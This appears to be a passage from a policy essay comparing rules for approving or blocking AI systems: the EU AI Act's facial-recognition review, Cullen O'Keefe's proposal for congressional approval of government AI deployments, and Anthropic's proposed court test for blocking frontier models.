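The reviewer may approve a use only if "objective evidence or clear indications" show that it is necessary and proportionate. The approval must limit when and where the police use the system and whom they look for. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, based only on the system's output.

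Suppose a child has disappeared, and a witness saw her near a railway station an hour ago. The police ask to search for her face on every camera in the city for a week. The reviewer might agree that facial recognition is necessary, because officers can't watch every platform, but allow the search only at that station and two connecting ones for 24 hours. If she isn't there, the police can return with evidence for a wider search.

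In an urgent case, the police can start before getting approval, but they must request it without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the reviewer refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The 24-hour limit is much stricter than the American seven-day limit.

The 24-hour limit applies only to the police's request, and the Act sets no deadline for the reviewer's decision. A search that starts on Friday night could be over before a reviewer reads the request on Monday. Deleting the data afterwards doesn't undo an arrest or inform the people whose faces the cameras scanned. National laws could fix this by requiring a reviewer on call and a decision within a day.

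The rule has applied since February 2025, but there is little public evidence of how reviewers use it. National authorities must report on police use every year, and the European Commission must publish combined figures. Those reports should show how many requests reviewers narrowed or refused, and how many searches began before approval. Like the FISA court's old approval rate, a total alone would be of little use for judging the review.

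An early dispute over whether the rule applied arose after Hungary changed its laws in March 2025 to let the authorities ban events such as Budapest Pride and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act, because attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the serious crimes the Act lists. Part of the dispute was whether checking police images shortly afterwards counts as "real-time". The Act is more lenient about searches of recorded footage, so police who want to avoid the strict rule have a reason to delay the search. To prevent this, the Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, but it doesn't specify how many minutes count as short.

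The rule also doesn't cover national security, which EU countries kept outside the AI Act. Police looking for a burglar therefore face more of the Act's controls than an intelligence service watching a crowd, although other laws may limit the service.

### O'Keefe's proposal for Congress

The European rule covers one technology. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe, a legal scholar at the Institute for Law & AI, proposes a broader rule for the US, under which Congress would have to approve particular AI systems before the executive branch uses them for the work most open to abuse.

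O'Keefe worries, as Forethought does in its warning about coups, that AI could replace people who might refuse an illegal order. The Senate already has to confirm department heads, and he argues that the design of an AI that does most of a department's work would matter at least as much as who heads the department.

He gives the example of a system that combines public camera footage, purchased data, intelligence and mortgage applications to find possible crimes. It would probably find thousands that nobody knew about. A government could then prosecute its opponents and ignore its friends, and a defendant would find it very hard to prove that they were prosecuted for opposing the government.

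Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases". O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the country. Using AI in these areas would be illegal unless a statute allowed it. Officials who deliberately broke the rule, and companies that deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties. The many agencies that do none of this work could carry on as before.

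Congress would approve two classes in advance. One is AI that is unlikely to threaten liberty, perhaps including narrow systems that do a single task, such as reading number plates. The other is testing and development, because agencies can't describe a system properly until they have built and tried it. Both classes need careful definitions so that an agency can't, for example, use a system on a million people for two years and call it a test.

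For anything else, the executive branch would send Congress a proposal. The proposal should describe the AI models and their safeguards, the test results, who may operate the system and for what purposes, how Congress will monitor it, and which later changes are allowed. A security update might not need new approval, but using a fraud detector to look for protesters would. Congress would then pass an ordinary law permitting that system. It could set an end date, start with a small deployment, or have the approval end automatically if the agency broke a condition.

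Few members of Congress could judge such a proposal alone, so O'Keefe would create an expert office called the Congressional AI Research Office. It would have its own technical staff, security clearances and secure computers. Some staff would work for the majority party, some for the minority, and some for both. The office would run some tests itself and check whether others' tests were sound. This resembles appointing both a reviewer and an opponent, because the minority's experts would have a reason to look for problems that the majority would rather not find.

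The proposal makes the government body that wants access to sensitive AI responsible for requesting approval. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* explains that AI companies can't do this well because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, so they can't see how an agency uses their models.

### Gridlock and pace

O'Keefe accepts that the strongest objection is the reliance on a divided and unpopular Congress. The lapse of Section 702 in June shows how serious this objection is. If Congress can't extend a programme that the intelligence agencies badly want, proposals for new AI systems could easily do worse.

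Under O'Keefe's scheme, the ban would stay in place if Congress did nothing. That would protect people from dangerous systems but also block good ones, such as a tool that helps investigators find abused children faster. Because 41 of the 100 senators can usually stop a bill, a minority could block every proposal without giving a reason.

Congress could reduce this problem by including approvals in its yearly defence and intelligence bills. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass these bills, and that members can add provisions to them more easily than they can pass a separate law. However, a controversial AI system could then be approved as part of a long bill that members are reluctant to vote down. Congress could also promise each proposal a vote within, say, 60 days, and exempt it from the Senate's 60-vote rule, as it has done for some trade agreements.

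The first obstacle is passing the scheme, since the president would have to sign a law that restricts the president, or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto. Voters gave Democrats control of both chambers in November 2026, as Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?* notes. From January, Congress will have more reason to want a check on the administration's AI but will still lack the votes to override a veto. Such a law may have a better chance near the end of a presidency, when neither party knows which president it will bind.

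The other difficulty is that models can change faster than Congress approves them. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in five months. If Congress took eight months to approve a system, the model named in the law might be out of date before anyone could use it. Agencies would then have to run an old model, which could be less secure, or start the approval process again.

O'Keefe's list of permitted changes partly solves this. Congress could approve the task, the users, the data and the safeguards, and allow a newer model that passes the same tests. The expert office could check the results within two weeks. But a more capable model may be dangerous in ways that those tests don't measure, so the law should require a new vote if the system gains new data or powers, such as the ability to apply for warrants itself.

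Forethought worries that slow adoption could leave a democracy weaker than its foreign rivals. This is a good reason to keep the list of protected uses short. It is a weaker argument for skipping approval of a system that chooses whom to prosecute, because a country doesn't fall behind its rivals by taking a few more months to review such a system.

### Anthropic's court test and the burden of proof

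Anthropic has proposed nearly the opposite rule for private models. In June it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

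This would fix several faults of the June directive. Commerce would have had to present its evidence to a judge, who could have asked why Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration. Based on the public evidence, the government would almost certainly have lost.

The test would also let through some models that most people would want to stop. Suppose a model could help a small group make a new virus, but the work would take a year. That risk may be catastrophic, but it isn't imminent in the ordinary sense. By the time the group was close to finishing, blocking the model would achieve little, or nothing if the developer had released the weights. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic would also have been choosing the test the government must meet to block Anthropic's own products. It has said it will rewrite a separate part of the bill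 that would override some state laws.

The schemes differ most in who loses when the evidence is unclear.

| Scheme | Who has to prove something | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| June export directive | The developer has to satisfy the government, on unpublished criteria | The model stays offline |
| US voluntary framework | Nobody, formally | The developer may release the model, at the risk of a directive |
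| EU facial recognition rule | The police have to show that the use is necessary and proportionate | The police may not use it |
| O'Keefe's proposal | The executive branch has to persuade Congress | The ban stays |
| Anthropic's bill | The government has to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available |

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models over a few years. The first tests clearly show that 13 are safe and one is too dangerous for the public. The results for the other six are unclear, but two of them are also too dangerous.

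If developers had to prove that their models were safe, the government would block all three dangerous models, but also four safe ones. If the government had to prove danger, it would block only one model, and two dangerous ones would reach the public. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but the burden of proof decides what happens to the six unclear models.

A government could combine the two rules. It might delay a model's release for up to 30 days, based on written evidence that the developer can see, and then have to prove its case to a court or allow the release. If the extra testing exposed one of the two hidden dangers, one dangerous model would still be released, and the four safe ones would each be delayed by a month. US courts have required something similar for film censorship since *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A censor may hold up a film only briefly, and must then go to court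 and prove that the law doesn't protect it. The law is unsettled on whether a model's answers have the same protection as a film, but the arrangement makes sense either way.

The court should also consider harm beyond the next few weeks. A better test than whether harm is "imminent" would be whether waiting for more evidence would make it impossible to prevent. The year-long virus project would meet that test because the group could copy everything it needed from the model early on. A jailbreak would not meet it if the model finds the same flaws that older public models can find.

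The burden of justification should also depend on the applicant. A state that wants to use AI to scan faces or choose whom to prosecute should have to justify each use, because the people affected usually can't refuse. A company that wants to sell a model is asking to do something the law normally allows, so the government should have to justify blocking it for long. The case for putting that burden on the government weakens as the possible harm grows, and it is weakest for downloadable weights, because courts can't recover every copy after release.
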